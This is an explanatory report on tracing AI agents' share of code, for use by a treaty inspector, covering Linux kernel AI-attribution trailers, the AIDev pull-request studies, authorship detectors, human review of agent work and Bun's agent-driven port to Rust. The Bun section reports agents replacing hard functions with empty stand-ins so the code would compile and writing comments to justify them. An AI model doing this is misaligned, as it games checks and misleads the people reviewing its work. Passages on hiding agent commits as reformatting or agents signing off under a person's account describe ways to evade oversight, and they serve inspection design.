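The benchmark's code is at least six years old, its three models are not the strongest available, and a detector designed for single lines might do better. But the test was easier than an inspection would be in one respect, because nobody edited the AI lines after the model wrote them. Every line therefore had a clear author, and the detectors were never tested on lines like Berg's five. Horikawa and colleagues' detectors also performed poorly on whole commits, which contain far more text than a line. Such scores would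 hardly justify an inspector in accusing a laboratory of breaking a treaty.

*Choose Your Own Adventure* reports interviews with eight developers who used AI tools. The interviews took place before the design of EvoGraph, an editor plug-in that records the history of AI-assisted work. One developer wanted software that would show which code was handwritten, which was AI-generated, and which prompts had produced it. Another had tried to commit after every AI change but found it "annoying" and often forgot. This developer also described forgetting earlier work after long sessions with Claude Code.

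The developers disagreed about whether a reviewer needs to know where code came from. One didn't care as long as it worked and looked good, while another thought the history would show which parts to check more closely. The sample was only eight developers in their twenties, and the interviews didn't test how accurately they could identify their own lines. Still, they were describing recent work and had no legal reason to misremember it, whereas a laboratory's staff would be answering questions about code that might be months old, with their employer's compliance at stake.

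## The Linux kernel's labels for AI-assisted commits

Line-by-line records need software that monitors every edit. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried a much simpler method, a one-line label on each commit that AI had helped write. They released the rule with version 7.0 in April 2026. By October, leading developers had agreed to drop the label but keep the requirement that a named person be responsible for every commit.

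### What a sign-off certifies

*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes two commit trailers. `Signed-off-by` names a person who is responsible for the commit, and `Assisted-by` names the AI tool that helped. Agents must never add a sign-off. The person who submits the work must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the work.

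The sign-off is much older than AI coding tools. A contributor who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the project adopted in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. She certifies that at least one of these is true:

- She created the contribution, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
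- It builds on earlier work whose open-source licence allows her to submit it.
- Someone who certified one of these points gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

She also accepts that the contribution and her sign-off will stay on the public record.

The certificate therefore concerns the right to submit code, whoever typed it. Maintainers, who each look after a part of the kernel, sign off on the patches they pass along even if they wrote none of the text. (A patch is a proposed change, which becomes a commit when a maintainer accepts it.)

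A patch written entirely by an agent doesn't fit the certificate well. The third option requires someone else to have already certified the patch, which an agent can't do. The first requires the signer to have created at least part of the work, and the kernel's policy doesn't address whether prompting an agent is enough, which is partly a question of copyright law.

### The argument over disclosure

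The debate began in June 2025, when kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a large language model (LLM) had written a patch merged under his name. In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, a comment on the news site LWN, the reader lucaswerkmeister (2025) was "baffled" that Levin had not disclosed this. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was also surprised, according to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025).

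Developers then proposed several labels. David Alan Gilbert suggested `Generated-by`, which would also cover older, rule-based tools. Levin preferred the existing `Co-developed-by`, although that label normally requires the co-developer's sign-off. Others suggested `Assisted-by`, which avoided calling the software a developer.

Some developers objected that the project had not yet decided whether to accept AI-assisted patches. Al Viro called the tools "a force multiplier" for people who already submitted machine-generated patches they didn't understand. Kees Cook thought nobody could enforce a ban. Mark Brown expected some contributors to use AI without saying so whatever the rule, and he saw this as a reason to encourage openness.

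Developers also disagreed about whether the information belonged in the permanent history. Jakub Kicinski argued that it mattered only during review. Supporters of a trailer replied that it would let the project find every patch from a particular tool if that tool turned out to cause bugs or copyright problems.

Senior kernel developers discussed AI-assisted patches at their annual Maintainers Summit in Tokyo in December 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the outcome was that a human must be accountable for every patch, contributors should disclose their tools, and purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome. Levin (2025) wrote the policy document later that month.

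In January, Lorenzo Stoakes argued that the kernel's guidance should address the risk of a flood of poor AI patches. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, disagreed in a reply to *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, writing that people who send such patches won't label them and that "the documentation is for good actors" (Torvalds, 2026). He wanted the text to treat AI as just another tool.

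### From a model's name to no label

The texts for versions 7.0 and 7.1 have the same wording and give this example:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The trailer names the AI tool and its model, followed by any specialised analysis programs. Coccinelle applies rule-based changes to code, and Sparse checks code for errors. In a copy of the documentation from September 2026, the example has become:

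```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

Brauner (2026) proposed the change in July in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He complained that the Git history had become free advertising for AI companies, and would have preferred no disclosure rule. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with the reasons he remembered for naming models. If a court ruling went against a model, or if a model tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw, developers could find the affected commits. He didn't know whether either use would ever be practical.

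Jeff Layton went further and proposed removing the label, because compliance was inconsistent and nobody had a clear use for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in a reply to *remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, wanted to keep the label. He had no interest in statistics, but he reviewed a patch differently if it had the label.

More commits carried the label with each count:

| Version | Commits with `Assisted-by` | Share of commits |
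|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 14,251 | 0.2% |
| 7.2, first test release | 706 | About 5% |
| 7.3, up to its seventh test release | 1,884 of 18,533 | 10% |

Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026) gives the figures for 7.0 and adds that many contributors were leaving the label out. His July email gives the count for 7.2, and LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports LWN's count for 7.3. These numbers do not show whether AI use grew, disclosure grew, or both.

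At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used LLMs. The share of commits that should have carried the label may be lower, since a contributor may use an LLM for only some patches, or only to ask questions. Still, the gap between use and labelling is large. According to LinuxStans, some contributors had never read the rule and others feared a backlash, while few maintainers asked.

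The summit agreed to drop the label, and Levin posted a patch to remove it from the documentation the next day. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) expected the removal to proceed, but IlSoftware.it's *Linux, cambia la regola sull'AI* said it wasn't yet final. Developers were still arguing about it on 16 October. The sign-off rule stays, and the summit suggested that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Git doesn't normally store that email, so someone with only the code and its history wouldn't see this information.

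Torvalds defended the decision by arguing that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. That reasoning would suit a treaty meant to preserve human understanding, but not a cap on agents' share of the work.

### The label as a definition

The policy has no threshold for how much AI help requires a label. Suppose Mira Osei's agent writes a whole function, tests it and drafts the commit message, while Jonas Berg writes a patch himself and takes one line from a chatbot. If Berg also discloses this, both commits end the same way apart from the name:

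```
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Mira Osei <mira@example.org>
```

A commit can carry the `Assisted-by` trailer even when an AI did nearly all the work. In the September text's procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs, the assistant finds a bug, tries to reproduce it, writes and tests a fix, and commits the result with that trailer. The assistant "must never send anything itself", so a person reviews the work and decides whether to submit it. That decision matters for accountability, but the label would be the same if the person had found the bug and written most of the fix.

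The policy also exempts "basic development tools", with editors, compilers and Git as examples. This sensibly spares contributors from listing every program they use. But some editors now contain agents, so a literal reading of the rule could exempt agent work.

A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, comes closer to a definition. It applies when a tool created "a meaningful amount of content" in a contribution. The developers don't define "meaningful", but their examples settle some of the cases that trouble a line count:

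| How the tool was used | Do the guidelines apply? |
|---|---|
| Completing a variable's name or a trivial pattern | No |
| Renaming a variable or reformatting a file | No |
| Writing one new function | Yes |
| Drafting a file that a person then cleaned up | Yes |
| Writing only the description of the change | Yes |

Under this approach, renaming a variable doesn't make an agent the author of a person's method, as it might under blame, and a person can't remove the agent from the record by tidying its draft. However, as the last row shows, a commit can fall under the guidelines even if a person wrote all the code, so a count of disclosures would not be a count of agent-written code.

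The guidelines also ask contributors to say which parts a tool affected and to include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. Like the conversation links in Agent Trace, those prompts could show who made a research decision.

During the 2025 debate, Steven Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure whenever AI "creates any algorithm for you". For research code, this might be a better test than how much of the code AI wrote. It would cover a new three-line training method and exempt a thousand lines of routine setup, although people would disagree about what counts as an algorithm.

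### Bans and a label with more detail

Other projects chose stricter rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics, according to It's FOSS. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that LLM-generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. With a ban, a project doesn't need to measure how much an agent did in each commit, but it still has to decide what counts as AI-generated. A ban also gives contributors more reason to hide their AI use, since disclosing it means rejection.

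b4, a tool that kernel developers use to handle patches, has experimented with more informative labels. Konstantin Ryabitsev described one in the discussion of Corbet's July patch:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

The words in brackets here describe what the model did. "Codegen" means it generated code, and "design" suggests it also helped decide how the change should work. Ryabitsev found it easy to instruct an agent to add such notes. Brauner quotes a related exchange in which a suggested set of comments ranged from translating a commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

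The b4 format is more useful to an inspector than the kernel's because Osei's and Berg's commits would look different under it. But "design" could mean that the agent proposed the whole approach or answered one question about it. The agent or the contributor also writes these words, and Git doesn't check them.

### `Co-authored-by` and counts of public commits

Git records only one author per commit, so programmers who work together list the others in a `Co-authored-by` trailer, and GitHub displays them as authors too. Claude Code adds this trailer for Claude by default. Unlike `Assisted-by`, it gives the software the same role as a human colleague, but neither trailer shows much about how the work was divided.

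These trailers make it possible to estimate an agent's share of public code without access to developers' computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported in June that Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. The article doesn't explain how the commits were counted, but the count probably relied on the trailer, because software cannot reliably recognise an agent's commits without a signature.

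The same article gives GitHub's total as 275 million commits a week, and 2.6 million is about 1% of that. Unless the figures cover different periods, they are consistent only if about 58 million of those commits were public. Confusing public commits with all commits would make the percentage wrong by a factor of almost five.

Counts based on trailers miss unsigned agent work, which made up most of the commits in the machine-checked mathematical proof described earlier. Maintainers can also remove contributors' labels, and Corbet reported in July that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping `Assisted-by` trailers before accepting patches. A count of public commits also excludes private codebases, where AI companies do most of the work that a treaty would restrict.

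The same counts can also overstate the agent's share. A trailer marks the agent as a contributor to the whole commit, even if it changed only one line. If a person writes some code and asks Claude Code only to commit it, the default trailer still names Claude. An agent that commits after every small step will also produce more commits than a person who saves a day's work in one. These errors don't cancel out predictably, so Claude Code's share of the work could be higher or lower than 4.5%.

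### What a treaty could borrow

The sign-off would be easy to adopt, since Git adds the line when a programmer commits with the option `-s`. Every commit in a laboratory's codebase could then name a person who accepts responsibility for it, so an inspector would know whom to question. But an agent on a researcher's computer can use the same option. A treaty could require a cryptographic signature made with a key that agents can't reach, which would at least show that the person had done something to approve the commit.

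The `Assisted-by` label would need more changes. Kernel contributors had fairly little to lose by disclosing AI use, yet most probably didn't do it consistently. A laboratory near a legal cap would have more to lose, so the agent's own software would have to write the labels, and the laboratory would have to keep them when it merged or rewrote commits. A treaty should probably also restore the model's name, which the kernel developers had little use for, because an inspector might need to find all the work of a model that a laboratory was not allowed to use.

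Even a complete set of labels would show only which commits involved an agent, not how much of each commit the agent wrote. The sign-offs would not show this either, because a researcher who signs 200 commits in a day may have read very few of them.

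## Agent pull requests approved by people

A pull request leaves a fuller record than a sign-off because it keeps the discussion, later commits and approval together with the code. This makes pull requests useful for examining whether a person who approves an agent's work becomes its author.

### From task to merge

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives a real example involving GitHub's agent, Copilot. The agent received an issue (a written description of a bug or task), wrote a patch, and opened a pull request with a detailed description. After a human reviewer commented, the agent made another commit and replied.

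A laboratory could work the same way. Suppose Mira Osei asks an agent to make a training run more stable. The agent decides to raise the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, writes the code and opens a pull request. Before the merge, people can act at five points:

| Point | What a person does | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning | Osei writes the issue and gives it to the agent | Her text and her name |
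| Steering | Osei tells the agent to handle interrupted runs too | Her comment and the agent's next commit |
| Reviewing | Jonas Berg reads the code and asks why the rise takes 2,000 steps | His question, but not how much he read |
| Editing | Berg changes 2,000 to 500 | A commit under his name |
| Approving | Berg approves and merges the change | His name and the time |

Osei chose the goal, the agent chose the method, and Berg chose the number of steps. If Osei's issue had asked for a gradual rise, the method would have been her decision too. If Berg had merged the code unchanged, his only research decision would have been to adopt it. That wouldn't make him the author of the code or of the choices before it, just as accepting an article doesn't make a journal editor its author.

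Some of these points may not involve a person. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the agent Devin can explore a codebase and select tasks independently. Approval may also come late in AI research, since an agent can run its experiments before anyone reviews the code and Berg decides whether the laboratory keeps the change.

If Osei approves the pull request that she asked the agent to write, she could count as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving her own. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) shows that independent review is more common for agent pull requests than it was for human ones if the agent counts as the author, but less common if the person who invoked the agent does, because often nobody else examines the change.

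### The AIDev dataset

Much of the evidence on agent pull requests comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built from public projects on GitHub. It contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 codebases, up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. This smaller set covers five agents: OpenAI Codex (21,799 pull requests), Copilot (4,970), Devin (4,827), Cursor (1,541) and Claude Code (459). Results that pool all five agents therefore mostly describe Codex.

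AIDev identifies each agent differently, as Ghaleb (2026) explains in *AgenTag*. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Cursor usually appears as the committer, and AIDev recognises Codex by its connection to GitHub. Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so AIDev finds its work only through the text it adds to commits and pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead searches for the names that Codex, Copilot and Cursor give their branches, the separate lines of work from which they open pull requests.

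These choices affect which agents seem important, so an inspector who counted pull requests could reach very different conclusions from one who counted commits. Claude Code accounts for 1.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's smaller set but 83% of the agent commits that Horikawa and colleagues labelled. Those commits are more recent and exclude Codex, so the figures don't contradict each other.

AIDev also has a comparison group of 6,618 pull requests labelled human, some of which are mislabelled. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 of them, or 5%. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues removed 1,044, or 16%, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though their total also includes pull requests from ordinary bots. Neither check would find agent-written pull requests that developers submitted under their own names without mentioning the agent. Comparisons between the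 groups may therefore understate the differences between human and agent work.

### Merging, review and editing

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in the average project, 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones entered the codebase without any human review. These figures are more useful for judging approval than an overall merge rate or review time, neither of which Li and colleagues report for AIDev. A single merge rate would also hide important differences, because acceptance varies with the type of task and no agent does best on every type, according to work that Horikawa and colleagues cite.

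Duma and colleagues looked at who took part in reviews, whether or not the project accepted the change. These shares come from their counts:

| | All agent pull requests | Agent, in shared projects | Human, in shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In projects that have both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing the two kinds about equally often. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' work in the first column therefore comes from differences between projects.

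In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Not counting these instructions or commands to other automated systems, people left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one.

Someone may have approved a pull request that has "no recorded review". Duma and colleagues' total of 39,122 comments on agent pull requests equals AIDev's count of general discussion comments, and AIDev lists formal verdicts, such as "approve", separately. They therefore probably missed approvals that came without a comment, which are also the ones most likely to be nominal.

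People may need more rounds to review agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention or worse code, and they don't measure how much time reviewers spent.

Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests were changed further, for example to fix bugs or follow the project's conventions. People probably edited a smaller share by hand, because a reviewer can also ask the agent to make the correction. In another study they cite, people guided agents and enforced conventions more often than they edited code directly. Counting human edits would miss this guidance, which may be most of what the person contributed.

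### AI assistance and AI authorship

Rahman and colleagues distinguish AI assistance from AI authorship, a distinction that a treaty might adopt. They count a pull request as human if a person controls the process and remains the main decision-maker, even when using AI tools. They count it as AI-authored if an AI system appears to have produced much or most of the change.

A pull request can fit both halves of this distinction, because one concerns control and the other concerns production. If Osei specifies every detail of a function and an agent writes all of it, she is the main decision-maker and the agent produced the code. Rahman and colleagues didn't need to resolve such cases, because they studied perceived authorship, meaning a reviewer's impression of who mainly wrote a change. The drafters of a treaty would have to decide which half takes priority.

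The practitioners in their October 2026 survey came from 31 countries and answered matching questions about human and AI-authored pull requests. Rahman and colleagues recruited reviewers from projects in AIDev, developers from other established open-source projects, and people on LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. The respondents described a stricter standard for AI work:

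| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve but record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

About a third of the reviewers also chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" as one of the most useful things to receive with an AI-authored pull request, twice the share who chose it for human-authored ones. The share who chose a named maintainer was similar for human work (13.8%) and AI work (12.6%). The reviewers seem to have wanted evidence that someone understood the code, which a name alone doesn't provide.

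The survey measured what people say they do. Each question about human work appeared just before its AI counterpart on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to answer the two differently. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers may therefore not always be as strict as they report.

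### What remains when the labels are missing

A laboratory's labels may be incomplete, so an inspector might try to infer authorship from the pull requests themselves. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb trained a model to identify the agent behind each of 33,580 AIDev pull requests, using 41 measurements of their descriptions, commits and code. The model's overall F1 score was 97.2%, an average that gives most weight to the common agents. Its F1 score was 99% for Codex and Copilot but 67% for Claude Code, and it recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

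The more serious limit for an inspector is that every pull request in this test came from an agent. The model only had to identify which of five known agents wrote each one, so its 97.2% score is not evidence that it can distinguish human work from agent work.

In AgenTag, Ghaleb removed explicit signs of each agent's identity and tested whether human and agent pull requests could still be told apart. With equal numbers of each, the system achieved an F1 of 0.89. It scored 0.85 from the title and description alone, but only 0.65 from the code alone. For identifying which agent was involved, text and general features of the change gave an F1 of 0.909. Adding the code changes gave 0.907, and three other ways of representing code didn't improve the result.

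AgenTag thus mainly recognises how an agent describes a change. If Berg wrote some code himself and asked an agent to write the description, it might attribute the whole pull request to the agent. It also assigns only one label per pull request, so it couldn't separate Berg's edit from the agent's code.

A detector's score on equal groups of agent and human work can mislead in a laboratory where agent work is rare. An F1 of 0.89 corresponds roughly to misclassifying 11% of each group. Suppose agents opened 59 of 1,000 pull requests, which matches the 5.9% share of agent commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test data. The detector would find about 53 of the 59, but it would also flag about 104 of the 941 human ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. If agents had opened 800 of the 1,000, about 97% of the flags would be correct.

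Horikawa and colleagues still had this problem when they flagged fewer commits. Among the 1% of commits that one of their detectors scored as most suspicious, only 31.6% carried an agent label. Detectors also performed badly on agents absent from their training data. One trained on the other agents detected just 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold. This would matter in an AI laboratory, because its newest agents are probably not in any public dataset.

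Results also change over time. A detector trained in June 2025 scored 0.83 on Copilot's commits that July (guessing scores 0.5). Without retraining, its score fell to 0.61 the following May and recovered to 0.78 in August. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that changes in Copilot's standard commit text may explain this. If a treaty relied on such a detector, a change in the wording of commit messages might look like a fall in agent work.

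### When approval is a decision

One argument for treating approval as a real decision is that the approver can refuse. If Berg rejects the agent's change, the laboratory doesn't adopt it. Calls for human approval of AI self-improvement assume that this power matters. The survey provides some support, since many respondents said they would block AI-authored code they couldn't verify. Approval also gives an inspector someone to question, as a sign-off does.

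But the power to refuse a pull request has little effect if nobody has time to use it. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes and Berg's agents open six pull requests a day, so he needs three hours to review them. If the laboratory runs more agents and they open 40 a day, he needs 20 hours. If he spends only two minutes on each, his name will still appear on every approval. Of the 158 survey respondents who explained why AI-authored pull requests were harder to approve, 27% mentioned the size or volume of the changes.

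Laboratories can use AI reviewers to keep up, and many public projects already do. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. An AI reviewer might help Berg by pointing him to the riskiest lines, but if he approves whatever it recommends, it has in effect made the decision.

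The public data don't prove that agents caused this problem, since people in the same projects took part in reviewing human pull requests about as often as agent ones. The argument about volume is stronger for AI laboratories than for the projects in these studies, because a laboratory can add agents much faster than it can train people to review their work. This is an inference from how agents scale, because the studies cover only public code.

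Approval should count as a human decision only if the person examined the change closely enough that they might have refused it. Even then, it should count only as a decision to adopt the code.

### Signs of substantive review

An inspector can't observe what a reviewer was thinking, but some traces could help distinguish examination from nominal approval.

**Time spent.** GitHub records when someone opens, reviews and merges a pull request, but one that stays open for two days may have received only two minutes of attention. Software could log how long the code was on Berg's screen, but he might have left the window open while he had lunch. If he approved 3,000 changed lines after 40 seconds, though, he didn't read them. Time is therefore more useful for ruling out a careful review than for proving one.

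**Changes requested.** A question about why the learning rate rises over 2,000 steps suggests that Berg understood the code. But it would add no more to a raw count of comments than "thanks" or an instruction to fix the formatting. Duma and colleagues tried to separate substantive comments from routine ones and gave up because the two overlapped too much. A better agent should also need fewer corrections, so a decline in change requests could mean either better code or less attention from reviewers.

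**Rejections.** A reviewer who has approved 500 agent pull requests in a row deserves a closer look, but the agent may write good code, or Osei may discard its failures before the agent opens a pull request. A minimum rejection rate would be a poor rule because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound or trivial changes.

Many projects run tests automatically on every pull request, so a passed test doesn't show that a person did anything. The agent may also have written the tests and repeated its own mistake in them. A test that Berg designed himself, or an experiment he reran under different conditions, would be better evidence. The laboratory's computers could record this, but an agent with access to his account could start the same run.

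These signs are more useful together than separately. If Berg approves large changes within seconds, never asks a question and never runs anything, his approvals are very likely nominal. The opposite pattern is weaker evidence of real review, because a laboratory that knew what the inspector counted could produce more of it without reviewing any better.

A more direct test would be to submit pull requests with known faults, without telling the reviewers which ones, and record how many they approve. If Berg caught 18 of 20, his approval would clearly affect what enters the codebase. The faults would have to be realistic, and someone would have to stop any he missed from reaching live systems. Reviewers might also be more careful during an inspection than in an ordinary week. Even a reviewer who caught every fault might have had no say in which experiments the agents ran.

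## The port of Bun to Rust, where agents rewrote human code

An agent can also rewrite code that people designed years earlier, and the history may then show only the agent. One of the largest public cases is Bun, a program that runs and builds software written in JavaScript and TypeScript. In May 2026, agents took 11 days to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig (excluding comments) into Rust, another programming language.

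The main account of the port is Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model that translated the code. He therefore has an interest in presenting the port as a success.

Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. The agents' work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

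### How Sumner and the agents divided the work

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to many copies of Claude. Up to 64 copies worked at once, in roughly this order:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Agents examined every field of every data structure and proposed how long the program should keep it in memory.
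3. They translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong.

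Sumner made the large decisions. He chose Rust, had the agents translate everything at once, and told them to keep the Zig version's architecture. When something went wrong, he usually changed the workflow and left the code to the agents. At one point, the agents were replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins so the program would compile, then writing long comments to defend these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

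He also decided to merge the result. The change added 1,009,272 lines, about 64 for every minute of the 11 days and nights, so he can't have read all of it closely. He compared many passages with the Zig originals, checked that the agent reviewers were catching discrepancies, and otherwise relied on the tests. His interventions changed the code, so his approval was more than nominal, but agents were probably the only reviewers of many individual lines.

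The port is now in wide use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. In August, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust. Shortly before, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, had complained of repeated delays. Piirainen also doubted that the port had made Bun's memory handling safe, because so much of the code switches off some of Rust's checks. In July, Sumner had said that about 4% of the code did this and that he expected the share to fall.

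### What blame can show

Git blame should now attribute nearly every line of the Rust code to the port or a later commit, judging from how the merge worked. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported that the merge removed only a few thousand lines, and OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* reported that the developers planned to delete the Zig code later. The Rust files were therefore new, and blame normally traces a new file's lines no further back than the commit that created it.

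The author that git blame shows for those lines depends on how Sumner configured the agents' machines. If it shows his name, it will be wrong about his colleagues' work and right only by coincidence about functions he first wrote in Zig. The existing tests should keep their old history, because they are in TypeScript and didn't need to be translated.

One line from Sumner's post, in Zig and then in Rust, shows how little text survived:

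```
if (existing == .import) {
if existing == symbol::Kind::Import {
```

Both lines make the same check. The comment just above each line is identical in the two versions and explains why TypeScript treats imports differently. Blame can search other files for copied text, so it could probably trace the comment to the Zig file. It would then attribute the comment to its original author and the code below it to the port.

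To credit the code's original authors, an inspector would have to match each Rust function with its Zig predecessor and run blame on the last Zig version, which is still in Git. Matching files should be fairly easy, because the agents translated them one by one. Matching functions would be harder, because the agents renamed some and moved others while splitting the project into about 100 parts. Content hashes would not help, because most of the text changed. A laboratory could avoid much of this work by having its agents record which original function each new one came from as they translate.

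Even a perfect match wouldn't always lead to a person on Bun's team. Bun began as a line-for-line port of part of another tool, esbuild, which Sumner translated from Go into Zig without AI, so some functions have a history in that project too. Porting from other projects has continued, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a type checker ported from typescript-go.

Agents had probably written some of the Zig code already. In an August post that Piirainen quotes, Sumner wrote that six months earlier most of Bun's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude, and that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

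### Whether a translation is a new contribution

The argument against treating the agents as authors is that they added little of their own. Sumner wanted the Rust code to look as if a program had converted it from Zig, and he says anyone who understands the old code can understand the new code. If translating code made someone its author, Sumner would be the author of the code he copied from esbuild.

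But Rust needs information that the Zig code didn't contain, including how long each piece of data must stay in memory, so the agents had to work it out and add it. They also introduced mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke afterwards) and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig assertion (a check that a condition holds) contained a function call that Bun relied on. The agents wrote a Rust assertion that looked equivalent, but Rust leaves this kind of assertion out of release builds, along with any function call inside it.

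A treaty could record the design and the translation as separate contributions. The whole port should then count towards a limit on agents' labour, because Sumner estimated that it replaced three years of an engineer's work. But little of it would count towards a limit meant to keep people in charge of research choices, because Sumner chose the goal and the general method.

### Renaming, moving and reformatting

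Refactoring raises the same question on a smaller scale. Suppose Mira Osei wrote a 1,000-line training program by hand, and 400 of the lines use a variable called `lr`. If an agent renames it `learning_rate` and commits the change under its own account, `git blame` attributes 40% of her program to the agent.

Git's options for correcting this would have very different effects here:

| Blame option | What it can restore | What it misses | Lines left with the agent |
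|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All 400 renamed lines | 400 |
| `-w` | Lines in which only the spacing changed | Lines that a formatter split or joined | 400 |
| `-M` | Blocks that moved within a file | Lines whose wording also changed | 400 |
| `-C` | Blocks that came from another file | Lines whose wording also changed | 400 |
| `--ignore-rev` | Older versions of lines that a chosen commit changed | Lines with no clear predecessor | 0, if every match is right |

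Git's *blame-options.txt* illustrates the `-M` option with a commit that swaps two blocks of code. Ordinary blame typically credits one block to its original commit and the other to the commit that made the swap, while `-M` credits both to the original. The same document describes `-C`, which first searches files changed in the same commit and searches more widely when repeated. By default, a match between files needs at least 40 letters and digits, so blame won't trace a short line moved alone to another file.

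The last option, `--ignore-rev`, makes blame skip a commit and trace each line it changed to the earlier version. A project can also keep a list of commits to skip. For a simple rename, every line has an obvious predecessor, so blame should credit all 400 to Osei again. But Git has to guess which old line corresponds to each new one, and its developers warn that a match "may still be incorrect".

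Errors are more likely if the agent reformats old code and adds new code in the same commit. If it also adds 30 lines, ordinary blame attributes 430 of 1,030 lines to it, or 42%, although it wrote only 30, or 3%. If the inspector skips the commit, Git may attribute some of the new lines to Osei because they resemble Osei's, and the agent's share could fall below 3%. A laboratory could also hide agents' research by listing the commits that contain it as reformatting, so the inspector should compile the list of commits to skip herself.

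### How often agents refactor

Agents often combine refactoring with other work. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 14,998 commits to Java files from 12,256 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset, most of them by OpenAI's Codex. They found 51,412 refactorings using software that compares the structure of the code before and after each commit.

In 26.1% of the commits, the software found refactoring and the message contained a word or phrase associated with refactoring. The other commits contained 36.6% of all the refactorings, which suggests that agents made these while adding features or fixing bugs. The true proportion of refactorings made during other work may be higher, because the list of phrases includes common words such as "fix" and "add". A message about adding a login page could therefore count as stating an intent to refactor.

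In the commits that seemed to be labeled as refactoring, the most common operation was renaming a variable, which made up 7.6% of the refactorings, compared with 3.3% in an earlier sample of human work. Renaming variables, attributes, parameters and methods together made up about 22% of the agents' refactorings. Moving a class, a large unit of Java code, accounted for another 5.3%. Five commits contained almost a third of those moves, so a single commit can change who last edited a large amount of code.

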